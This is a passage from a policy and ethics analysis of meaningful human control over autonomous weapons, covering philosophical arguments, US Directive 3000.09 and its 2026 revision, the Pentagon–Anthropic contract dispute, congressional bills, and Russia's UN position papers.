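Sparrow later developed an argument of this type in *Robots and Respect*. According to a 2016 reply by other philosophers, also called *Robots and Respect*, he claims that autonomous weapons, unlike weapons people already accept, fail to convey respect for enemy combatants or even convey disrespect. The philosophers argue that this difference is illusory. Artillery supports their point, since it is hard to see what respect a gun crew conveys to people 20 kilometres away whom it never sees.

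A blunter objection is that people gain nothing from being killed by a human rather than a machine, and that requiring a human may lead to more deaths if machines make fewer mistakes. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has long argued that robots could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they need not protect themselves and do not shoot out of fear or anger. American officials have likewise said that autonomy in weapons can help protect civilians. Suppose, using invented figures, that soldiers at a checkpoint wrongly kill five drivers in every ten thousand, while a machine would wrongly kill two. Anyone who insists on using soldiers has to justify the three additional deaths, and the fact that a person made the decision seems a poor justification to offer the families.

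A defender of dignity can say that dignity limits how we may treat people, whether or not they benefit. Most of us think it is wrong to mutilate a corpse, though the dead person is no worse off. This explains how a killing by machine could be wrong without being worse for the victim, but not why avoiding that wrong is worth three lives.

A better reply is that the comparison is unfair. The machine could be compared with a soldier who has the same cameras and software, rather than with a frightened soldier relying on his own eyes. The better-equipped soldier can see the child that the software has detected in the back seat, and can also notice things the software has missed. The machine has a clear advantage only where a person is too slow, the radio link has failed, or the soldier would make the results worse by overruling good advice. The claim that the machine makes fewer mistakes also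 has to hold in combat. The ICRC argues that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable there than in peacetime, partly because the enemy will use decoys, spoofing and hacking against them.

Dignity also doesn't easily explain the rule that the ICRC itself wants. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), an ICRC blog post from this December, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. But the ICRC would still let them attack tanks, fighter jets and warships, most of which have people inside. If it is degrading to kill an infantryman by matching data to a profile, it is presumably degrading to kill a tank crew that way too. The legal argument explains the distinction better, because a working enemy tank is still a military objective an hour later, while a man standing next to it may have surrendered or been wounded by then.

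The dignity argument is better at explaining why people recoil from these weapons than at guiding what an officer should do. Of the three arguments, only this one might require a human decision about each person killed, and it is also the most vulnerable to evidence that machines make fewer mistakes.

### What "meaningful human control" requires

In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 began pressing for "meaningful human control" over attacks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven restate the principle as a requirement that humans, rather than computers and their algorithms, should remain in control of the relevant decisions about lethal operations, and therefore morally responsible for them. The principle was meant to cover each individual attack, which is more demanding than requiring commanders to control a weapon in general.

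The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude token involvement. Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it covers both the mental judgement and the physical act needed to stop a weapon doing harm. An officer may judge correctly that her drone is about to hit a bus, but she also needs to be able to turn it away.

The phrase caught on with campaigners and many governments, and the ICRC used it in the title of a statement as recently as November (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026). But it left open what counted as enough control. Some scholars thought an army had enough if it followed NATO's normal targeting procedures when planning an attack. Others thought an operator had to make a decision shortly before each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote their paper because policymakers and engineers had no theory from which to derive regulations or designs.

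They propose two necessary conditions. One, "tracking", requires the whole system, including the people and software as well as the weapon, to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. Whether it does depends on how it would behave if the facts were different. For example, the system would have to detect any children at the target and stop the attack because of them, but not report children when there were none. They adapted this test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false.

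Software that had learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies illustrates the condition. It sorted new pictures successfully, but it was relying on the snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves and none of the huskies. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A weapon with this kind of flaw might hit only tanks for months, then hit other things once the war moved to a place where they had the background its software associated with tanks.

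The "tracing" condition requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person who was involved in designing or using it, understood what it could do, and accepted that others could fairly blame her. That person's decision may come long before the harm. A drunk driver may be in no state to control his car when he crashes, but we still blame him because he chose to drink. Likewise, a pilot should check before take-off that her aircraft's automatic systems will let her do what she ought to do in an emergency. She may be to blame for a crash if she could have found the fault and didn't look, but responsibility passes to the designers if they made it impossible for her to find.

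These conditions are more permissive than they sound, because the system can respond to the reasons of a designer or a lawmaker, and nobody has to approve a target. They are also strict, because the system must demonstrably respond to the right reasons, and a person's mere presence doesn't show that it does. The conditions don't establish which reasons are right. The paper accepts that people may disagree about this, and that a system could meet both conditions and serve a bad cause.

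The ICRC approaches the problem from the other end. It would restrict what a weapon can encounter, so that a person can foresee what it will do. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For the rest, ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* recommends a combination of limits:

- on targets, for instance only objects that are military by nature, such as radars, tanks and warships, which would exclude a civilian bus that carried troops this morning
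- on how long the weapon operates and over how large an area
- on scale, which includes the number of strikes in one operation
- on situations, for instance only where there are no civilians or civilian objects
- on how people and the weapon interact, so that someone supervises it and can intervene or switch it off in time.

These limits fit the tracking condition quite well. A crude weapon can respond to every fact that matters if very few of those facts can change where it operates. A gun that fires at anything approaching a ship at missile speed doesn't have to be able to recognise civilians if no civilians nearby could be travelling that fast.

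The ICRC says its proposals reflect current practice, in which armies use most autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent, typically against targets such as missiles and radars, and supervise nearly all of them in real time. But it also sees armies moving towards swarms, a wider range of targets and loitering weapons that search for them. Limits that barely restrict armies now could hamper one that wants autonomous drones because the enemy is jamming its radio links on a front line that runs through towns. The ICRC does not claim existing law already contains all of these limits, and its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to go beyond that law where necessary. For example, it proposes prohibiting weapons that a person triggers by "presence, proximity or contact", which is how the treaty banning anti-personnel mines describes those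 mines.

### A button, a road and a veto

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre used the case of a man who sits in front of a light and a button to show that a human in the loop might not be in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the example. Whenever software finds a target, the light comes on and the man presses the button to approve the attack. No attack can happen without him, and he could refuse, but he has no reason to refuse one attack rather than another because the light always looks the same.

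If a spring pressed the button instead, the army would attack the same targets. If the software reliably avoided children and ambulances, the attacks could meet the tracking condition because of the people who designed and tested it, and the commander who installed it might answer for the attacks. The man with the button would still contribute only a short delay. This suggests asking about any approval what could have appeared on the screen that would have made the person say no. Even if the man had a picture and a map, the answer might be "nothing" if he pressed by habit.

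Suppose a commander wants to keep enemy armour off one kilometre of road between two and three in the morning. The civilians left the valley last week, and three nights of drone surveillance have shown none on the road. She releases a weapon that attacks tracked armoured vehicles, hits three at most and then shuts down. She keeps a camera on the road and can switch the weapon off early. But she goes to deal with something else and never sees a target, while a lieutenant watches the camera feed with orders to stop the attack if anything unexpected appears.

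The weapon is autonomous by the American definition, and the commander is out of the loop once she leaves the screen. Yet she can explain why each tank was a target, why she expected no civilians there, and what would have changed her mind, such as a tractor on the road the night before. The legal argument permits this kind of judgement in advance. It has gaps, because one of the tracked vehicles could be an armoured ambulance, or a crew could climb out with their hands up just before the weapon strikes, which is why the lieutenant matters. Anyone who thinks a person must decide about each death will object to the whole arrangement. If she signed the same order for a whole district and for twelve hours, three nights of watching one road would give her almost no idea what the weapon might hit.

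The last case is a sergeant who supervises a weapon in a town. When the weapon selects a vehicle, a box appears around the vehicle on her screen for two seconds, and the weapon fires unless she presses "stop". Suppose she takes half a second to notice the box, and her signal takes half a second to reach the weapon. That leaves her one second to work out whether a van is carrying soldiers or a family, and to press the button. If she looks away, the weapon hits the van. A log of a hundred attacks she didn't stop would look like a record of a hundred decisions, although she might have made very few.

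A sailor beside a ship's anti-missile gun may also have only two seconds to intervene. That can be enough, because somebody decided before switching the gun to automatic that nothing friendly should be approaching at such speed, and the sailor only has to catch an obvious fault. In the town, almost everything the law requires a person to judge is still undecided when the box appears. The value of a veto therefore depends on how much is left to decide when it becomes available. *Operationalising human control*, an article on the Australian military site Grounded Curiosity, suggests that autonomous systems may have to work at human speed so that people can intervene.

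The usual terms poorly reflect how much control each of these people has. The man with the button is in the loop, the sergeant is on it, and the commander who chose the road and the time is out of it, yet she has far more control over who dies than either of them.

### Five conditions

The person who decides must meet conditions that the commander meets and the others do not. These conditions apply whether the decision is about one target or everything a weapon could hit within set limits.

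- Information: she knows enough about the target and its surroundings, or about whatever in the area could match the profile, to notice a mistake. A label that reads "launcher" does not help her to find out whether the label is right.
- Time: she can examine the evidence and ask for more before the weapon acts, and somebody can reconsider if the situation changes.
- Competence: she understands the relevant law and the weapon, including what its sensors measure and how darkness, weather and jamming affect them. A pilot with a laser-guided bomb has to know what smoke does to a laser, and this is the same kind of knowledge.
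- Power to refuse: if she says no, the attack does not happen, and she can say no without wrecking her career.
- Responsibility: she knows beforehand that she will have to answer for the decision, and investigators can find out afterwards that it was hers.

Having plenty of one thing that human judgement requires, such as time, does not make up for lacking another, such as information. An hour to decide does not help someone who has no information about the target. No fixed number of seconds or images is right for every attack, since a lone warship at sea needs less study than a van in a market.

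One person has to meet all the conditions, or at least the people who share them have to talk to each other. In the strikes described earlier, an analyst, an operator, a lawyer and a commander each make part of the decision. If the analyst doubts the identification but can't stop the strike, and the commander can stop it but never hears of the doubt, nobody has made an informed decision, even though the army as a whole has both the information and the power to refuse.

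That person must also be someone who plans, orders or carries out the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would let a system respond to its designers' reasons, but a designer working three years earlier doesn't know who will be in the valley on the night of an attack. Grounded Curiosity takes the stricter view that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control when soldiers use the weapon, which better fits the law's wording on precautions. Good design still matters a great deal because it can give that person better information and a working stop button.

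A commander could meet all five conditions and still order a massacre. The conditions ensure only that a person has really made the decision, so the rest of the law has to deal with bad decisions.

### Blame without control

Responsibility is the easiest condition to satisfy on paper, because a government only needs to write somebody's name on a form. Holding that person responsible is fair to the extent that the other four conditions are also met. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes what can happen when they are not. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who built and managed it.

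All of her main cases are civilian. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also put up with a recurring blockage in the pipes for weeks to avoid shutting down the reactor.

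In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected. Four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, the aircraft crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports focused on the pilots, who had raised the nose when they should have lowered it. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on that aircraft. The two junior pilots had most of their experience in aircraft where they spent more time monitoring the computers than flying.

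In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in safety features were disabled while Uber's system was driving.

Elish does not say that these operators were blameless, and some of them made serious mistakes. She writes about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, and three well-known accidents can't show how often the pattern occurs. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Investigators had months to examine the overdoses before the press reported them, and the blame fell on the software. So the pattern seems most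 likely when an accident is sudden and public and an operator is close at hand.

If the sergeant's weapon destroys a van with a family inside, the log will show that she had a stop button and did not press it. But someone else chose the two-second limit, the target profile and the town. That person had the time and information she lacked, so an inquiry into the deaths should begin with them.

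## The United States: "appropriate levels of human judgment"

American officials who promise that people will keep control of lethal force often rely on one sentence in Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012, and the January 2023 revision left the sentence almost unchanged. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement is looser than it sounds, and much of the looseness is deliberate.

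### What the clause requires

The duty concerns design, so it falls on the people who specify, build and buy a weapon. They could do everything the clause requires before a soldier touches the weapon.

Other parts of the directive apply more directly to the people who use the weapons. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise this judgement, and anyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon must do so with "appropriate care" and within the law of war. The closest to a direct order is one of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates. Under it, personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the AI they use. This principle places the duty on people, but it repeats the word "appropriate", which makes the original clause so hard to apply.

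The directive leaves the judgement to "commanders and operators" but does not divide the work between them or set a minimum rank. A brigade commander could make all the judgements beforehand from a map, leaving the operator only to activate the weapon.

They must be able to exercise judgement over "the use of force", which is broader than judgement over each target. The Congressional Research Service takes it to mean human involvement in deciding "how, when, where, and why" to employ a weapon, a list that does not include the choice of target. Suppose a commander launches the Lapwing, the hypothetical drone from earlier, in automatic mode over a ten-kilometre square because an enemy column is there and the civilians have left. She has decided how, when, where and why to use it, but the drone selects which vehicles to destroy. The clause permits this if the Pentagon considers her level of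 judgement appropriate.

So the directive doesn't require a human in the loop, and far from banning autonomous weapons, it sets out how officials may approve them.

The clause also does not specify who decides what is appropriate. The service that designs the weapon has to make a first guess, senior officials may review it, and the commander who uses the weapon decides whatever is left open. All of them work for the same department, and the directive binds only that department, so a drone operated by the Central Intelligence Agency would fall outside it.

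Of the five conditions for an informed decision set out earlier, the directive does best on competence. It requires operators and commanders to understand the limits of a weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to confuse it. The directive is weaker on information. Controls must be easy to understand and show the status of the system, but the directive does not require them to show the operator the target or who is next to it. It also sets no minimum time for considering a decision. On the power to refuse, it requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off, although some of the weapons it allows may be impossible to recall after launch.

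The glossary also shows that the Pentagon accepts some mistakes. Minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, not refusing to engage targets at all. That is a reasonable position for an army, since every weapon sometimes hits the wrong thing. The directive requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Somebody is therefore supposed to turn "acceptable" into a testable number, but nobody has a comparable job for "appropriate".

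### Three signatures, twice

The directive's approval procedure has more force than its principle. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, must approve it at both stages. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second.

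Before development, the officials mostly examine how the weapon is intended to work. They verify that the design includes what commanders and operators need to exercise judgement, that the weapon will keep its attacks within the intended time and area, and that its targeting logic accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also need a preliminary legal review and a plan for testing.

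Before a weapon is fielded, testers must show that the weapon, its controls, the training and the doctrine together allow appropriate human judgement. They must test it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who is trying to defeat it, and show that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it starts doing something unintended. Someone must also keep watching for changes in the surroundings or the data that could make the weapon fail.

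This is a demanding list. A reviewer who took it seriously would want to know what the Lapwing does when farm lorries start using a road that only the enemy used last month. A diagram showing how an operator can abort the attack would not be enough.

The review starts rather late. For major programmes, formal development begins at a milestone well into the acquisition process, and for others after engineers have matured the technology and completed a preliminary design review. Fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A service can therefore build and test prototypes of an autonomous weapon before any of these officials has to approve it. That makes sense for research, since an early design gives officials little to review. But by the time the three officials see the weapon, the service may have spent a lot of money on it and told Congress how well it works.

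Some weapons skip the senior review altogether:

- semi-autonomous weapons, provided that nobody intends them to work autonomously in any mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against attacks that are very fast or very numerous
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, such as a gun on a robotic boat
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming.

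All the exemptions for autonomous weapons are limited to materiel targets, meaning equipment. Anyone who wants to field a weapon that selects individual people as targets therefore has to get the signatures or a waiver. This is probably the directive's firmest protection for people on the ground, though it gets less attention than the clause about judgement. It doesn't protect everyone, because equipment can have people inside, such as the crew of an attacking speedboat.

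An exempt weapon must still meet the human-judgement clause and pass its tests. Ordinary acquisition officials check it instead of the senior ones.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials asks. The directive does not define urgency or set an expiry date for waivers. Because the waiver covers only the review, the weapon's designers would still have to comply with the clause, and the separate section on testing would still apply, but no senior Pentagon official would have to confirm that they had complied.

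Congress has begun to monitor this. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver, and an earlier act requires a yearly report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Outsiders see much less. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing such weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The reviewers may well have formed a working idea of what "appropriate" means by approving some weapons and sending others back, but the public has no set of decisions to learn it from.

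### Why the word has no definition

The American government explained its choice of the word "appropriate" in an August 2018 paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. In a passage quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it called the term flexible because "there is not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context. The right level can differ across weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon.

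This is a good argument against a single rule. A rule requiring a person to approve each target would make a ship's anti-missile gun ineffective, and a rule loose enough for the gun would be far too loose for a drone searching for a van in a market.

Human Rights Watch prefers "control" to "judgment" and regards "appropriate" as too vague to restrain anyone. "Meaningful" is vague too, but it at least excludes a person who only presses a button when a light comes on. An appropriate level of judgement could be zero once the weapon is in the air, provided somebody exercised enough beforehand.

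The disagreement is about whether a standard that varies can still set a minimum, and it can. Doctors owe their patients reasonable care, which varies with the illness, and the phrase has meaning because courts have long decided cases and published the results. The Pentagon could do something similar without revealing secrets by describing a few hypothetical weapons and explaining which ones its reviewers would reject. The appropriate level of judgment does depend on the context, but until the Pentagon publishes such examples, an outsider has almost no way to show that an official has misjudged that context.

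### A promise the Pentagon would not put in a contract

In 2026 the argument moved to AI procurement. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, as Liang reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had safeguards against their use for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted contract changes that removed these safeguards, and Anthropic refused.

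Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February that autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to run them. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said that the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, and that it would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

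Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other defence contractors as well. Liang calls the Pentagon's actions in February and March unprecedented and coercive. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California suspended the measures in late March. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

The Pentagon and Anthropic were closer on autonomous weapons than their dispute made it seem. The Pentagon said it did not want to do what Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out, but it refused to be bound by a supplier. There is a serious case for that position. Limits on weapons ought to come from the law, and a contractual limit would require an unelected company to decide what counts as "fully autonomous", possibly during a war.

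American law did not forbid weapons that select their own targets, so "any lawful use" did not rule them out. The directive requires judgement and a review, but it is a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite, and its deputy secretary can waive the review. Parnell's statement therefore described what the department intended in February. It may have been sincere, but it would not have bound anyone in June.

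### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June President Trump signed the memorandum NSPM-11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. It also turned the position taken against Anthropic into presidential policy. The White House told national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system the forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to temporary exceptions.

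The stated reason, which is the best version of the Pentagon's argument, is that troops need confidence that their tools will work when they need them most. But this applies more clearly to a supplier that could switch off a system during a battle than to one that refuses beforehand to sell it for a particular purpose.

The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment". The White House criticises America's competitors for using AI with little regard for "appropriate human oversight", but its instructions for the new directive concern AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". These systems must also follow the memorandum's general policy that AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A system is controllable if someone can monitor it and its results and take corrective action.

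These properties are useful, but they do not amount to judgement. The chain of command determines who can order an attack, but not how much that person knows about the target. A system can be controllable in the memorandum's sense if a sergeant can switch it off after it has hit the wrong vehicle. The memorandum does not require the Pentagon to delete the old clause, so a new directive could keep it and still meet the memorandum's terms. The directive could also reduce the clause to a duty to obey orders and keep an off switch.

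Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week later. Gallego (2026) worried that a rushed update could speed up fielding, reduce testing, or limit people's ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. His arguments are mostly about American interests. Badly tested weapons could kill American troops, and if an incident killed civilians in an allied country, the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights there. An enemy who understood this might trick a weapon into causing such an incident.

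Gallego asked six questions and wanted answers by 26 June. Two of them cover decision-support software as well as weapons, which goes beyond the present directive. He asked, for example, how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire caused by an AI system's targeting recommendations. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body working on these weapons, had staff assigned to analyse harm to civilians. He did not ask what "appropriate" will mean in the new text, although his concern about judgement depends on that word.

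Later in June, Bloomberg reported on the revised joint targeting doctrine, which guides how commanders choose and attack targets. The doctrine reportedly states that humans initiate actions under present rules, and describes a possible future move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. That wording comes from Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Chinese-language summary by Russia's state news agency of Western press reports about an internal document. The exact words deserve some caution because they are reported indirectly and Sputnik has an interest in making the Pentagon look reckless.

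If the wording is right, the change matters a good deal, because an official could say that software initiates an attack "under human control" whether a person must approve the attack or only has a chance to stop it.

The doctrine reportedly adds that the speed of future wars and rivals' success with AI may require the American military to use fully autonomous systems. This is only a forecast, and the directive's review would still apply to a weapon that attacked without an operator's approval. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs said the changes came from years of study. Sputnik also mentions press reports that the military had used Maven, running on a Claude model, to select targets for its operations against Iran. If so, Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons did not keep its model out of targeting, because software that chooses targets for people to approve is not an autonomous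 weapon.

The Pentagon may have written a new clause, but the revised directive still does not appear to be public, so there is no new text to compare with the 2023 clause. The law requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain its reasons, but does not require it to tell the public. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex on the same timetable.

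When a new text appears, the clause on "appropriate levels of human judgment" may be its least informative part. The Pentagon could leave that wording unchanged and still alter the policy a great deal by adding an exemption, dropping one of the signatures or making waivers easier to obtain.

### Putting the human role into law

The Pentagon can rewrite its directive in 90 days, which makes it a weak basis for a lasting promise, and in June several senators tried to provide a stronger one through legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to approve a version of the annual defence authorisation bill that included rules on autonomous weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). Most of the language on autonomous weapons came from a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's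 Republican majority accepted it.

The most important change is that the Senate text would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", as Liang quotes it, whereas the directive requires designs that allow judgement. The army would have to show that people had used their judgement, and could no longer comply by buying a weapon with a good approval screen and then leaving it in automatic mode at will.

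The text would still not define "appropriate", but it would include requirements that an inspector could check. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and to step in or end an attack. The weapon would need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and it would have to give its controllers enough data to monitor it and keep records of how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

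The record-keeping rule resembles one in a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, large parts of which the committee adopted. Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would require records of the operator's actions, the target data and the weapon's decision logic, in enough detail for a review after the attack. Such records would make it harder to treat a hundred attacks that the operator didn't stop as a hundred decisions, since investigators could see what she did during each one, though they would still have to work out whether she had looked.

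The Senate text would also write the senior review into law, so that the Pentagon could not quietly abolish it. It would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, the only decision it takes away from machines completely. For other weapons, the committee supports autonomy and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of it.

The Coons and Reed bill may have a significant loophole. A memo on the bill described human oversight and manual override as requirements "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold", according to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026). That would make human involvement a temporary remedy for unreliable machines. It answers Amodei's objection, and would satisfy anyone who cares only about the number of mistakes. It would not satisfy anyone who thinks that the law places its duties on people, or that somebody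 should answer for each death, because even a reliable weapon is not a person. Much would depend on who set the threshold, and on whether tests on a range can establish reliability in a war.

The House preferred to leave more to the Pentagon. Its committee's bill was less detailed than the Senate's and directed the department to update its own policy, considering many of the same issues.

The Senate version then stalled when a motion to end debate on taking up the bill failed by 50 votes to 46 on 14 July, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its own version eight days later.

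While Congress argued over the rules, the Pentagon planned for many more of the weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes plans to choose a commander by 7 January and start operating by 1 October 2027. Such a command needs legislation, but according to the memo the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act. The command's stated mission is to build large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems quickly and win "the cost exchange" by destroying things that cost the enemy more than the drones cost the United States.

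The offices that would have to apply the safeguards are short of staff or face proposed budget cuts. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February. The Senate text requires rigorous tests and gives a central role to the Pentagon's independent testing office, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which could leave too few testers to meet the requirement.

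On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the defence bill, based on its own version and the House-passed bill. The House released a text the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had not settled everything. The committee's short announcement does not mention autonomous weapons, so it does not show whether the Pentagon will have to ensure that people exercise judgement or may keep buying weapons that merely allow it.

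## Russia: what its officials promise and what its weapons do

Russia readily uses the word "control", which the Pentagon avoids in its directive in favour of "judgment". An expert group on autonomous weapons meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. In its *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), Russia told the group that it was committed to human control over such weapons, however advanced they became. But it immediately added that operating a machine directly is not the only effective way to control it, and that each state should choose the form of control, which would let Russia decide for itself what counts.

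Most Russian statements on the subject come from the foreign ministry, which negotiates about weapons but does not use them. In 2022 the armed forces adopted a "Concept" on developing and using weapons with AI, which Russian diplomats cite by title without quoting. The Concept contains internal guidelines on human accountability, according to *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Gerald Mako's analysis for the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war institute at the US military academy. The guidelines may be strict, but outsiders cannot hold the defence ministry to them without seeing the text.

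President Putin said in January that Russia should dramatically increase its use of autonomous systems "in all spheres of life" and that putting barriers in the way was wrong, according to Interfax's *Russia should dramatically increase use of autonomous systems in all spheres* (2026). He also said security needed special attention. He was talking about technology in general, so the remark does not commit him to any position on who decides to fire.

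### What the papers promise

Five papers set out the position in detail. The oldest is the Russian Federation's *Потенциальные возможности и ограничения военного применения смертоносных автономных систем вооружений* (2019), written for the Geneva group. Russia restated the position in a submission for the UN Secretary-General's 2024 report on autonomous weapons, and a year later applied most of it to every weapon that uses AI. The newest paper, which Russia gave to UN consultations in June, covers military AI in general (Russian Federation, 2026).

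| Paper | Who decides on the use, or answers for it | Must anyone be able to step in? | What form must control take? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, autonomous weapons | The person who plans the operation | Yes, an operator or an "upper-level control system" | Each state decides |
| 2021, autonomous weapons | The official who gives the weapon its task and orders its use | Not stated | Each state decides, and it need not be direct |
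| 2024, autonomous weapons | The official who assigns the mission and orders the use | Yes, as in 2019 | Each state decides, and it need not be direct |
| 2025, all weapons with AI | The official who assigns the mission and orders the use | Yes, as in 2019 | Each state decides, and it need not be direct |
| June 2026, military AI | Not stated | Only as one possible method of control | Each state decides, and it need not be direct |

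Russia's 2026 paper is the loosest, and it omits the duty to allow intervention. This may not signal a change of policy, since Russia also omitted that duty in 2021 and restored it in 2024. Still, a Russian diplomat who relies on the 2026 paper no longer has to explain how anyone could stop a drone that has lost its radio link.

Even the older duty does not clearly require a person, because Russia wrote "a human operator or" an "upper-level control system". That system might be a command post staffed by officers or a program that directs a swarm. A program that could recall the drones would therefore apparently be enough.

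Russia also lists methods by which a state can exercise human control over a weapon. They include being able to intervene and switch it off, and limiting its targets, its area and how long it operates. These resemble the limits that the ICRC proposes, but the ICRC wants states to combine such limits and make them binding, while Russia mostly offers them as options. The list also includes testing, training, making the weapon more reliable, and supervising its production and disposal, although disposal involves no decision about whom to kill. Russia does not claim that any one of these methods is sufficient. Three of the papers separately require that a person or a system be able to intervene, but the June paper leaves even that optional.

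The June paper is also inconsistent about reliability. In it, Russia objects to bringing "reliability, explainability and traceability" into the international discussion because it considers these ideas subjective and not legal. Two pages later, the paper lists greater reliability first among the ways to maintain human control. The most likely explanation is that Russia is willing to judge reliability for itself but does not want others to hold it to that standard.

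None of the five papers requires a person to decide on each attack. They describe a decision to send the weapon on a mission. Russia wrote in 2025 that a human always bears responsibility for his decisions to use force, and that control rests on all the information available when he makes them. If an official assigns a drone's mission at noon and it attacks at two o'clock, control rests on the information available at noon. Mako also reads Russia as arguing that commanders can keep oversight by planning missions and having the authority to abort them, without being in the loop for every engagement.

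Russia still promises more than accountability after the fact. According to the 2024 submission, the official who assigns the mission should know how the weapon works and decide whether using it is advisable, and how. Of the five conditions for an informed decision set out earlier, Russia's position therefore covers responsibility and competence reasonably well, but it sets no minimum for time or information about the target. The commander who watched one valley road for three nights before releasing a weapon on it would meet the Russian standard, but so would any commander who had completed the training course and released the same weapon over a whole district for twelve hours.

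Russia came closest to promising more in 2024 and 2025, when it listed ways to reduce risk. One is continuous monitoring by an operator who can end the mission in an emergency, which would put a human on the loop. But Russia presented this as a measure states could take, and it does not appear in the June paper.

### A definition that leaves out most drones

Russia's promises about "lethal autonomous weapons systems" also depend on how it defines the term. In 2019, and again in 2024, it proposed a definition that covers only uncrewed systems "other than ordnance" that carry out missions "without any involvement of the operator".

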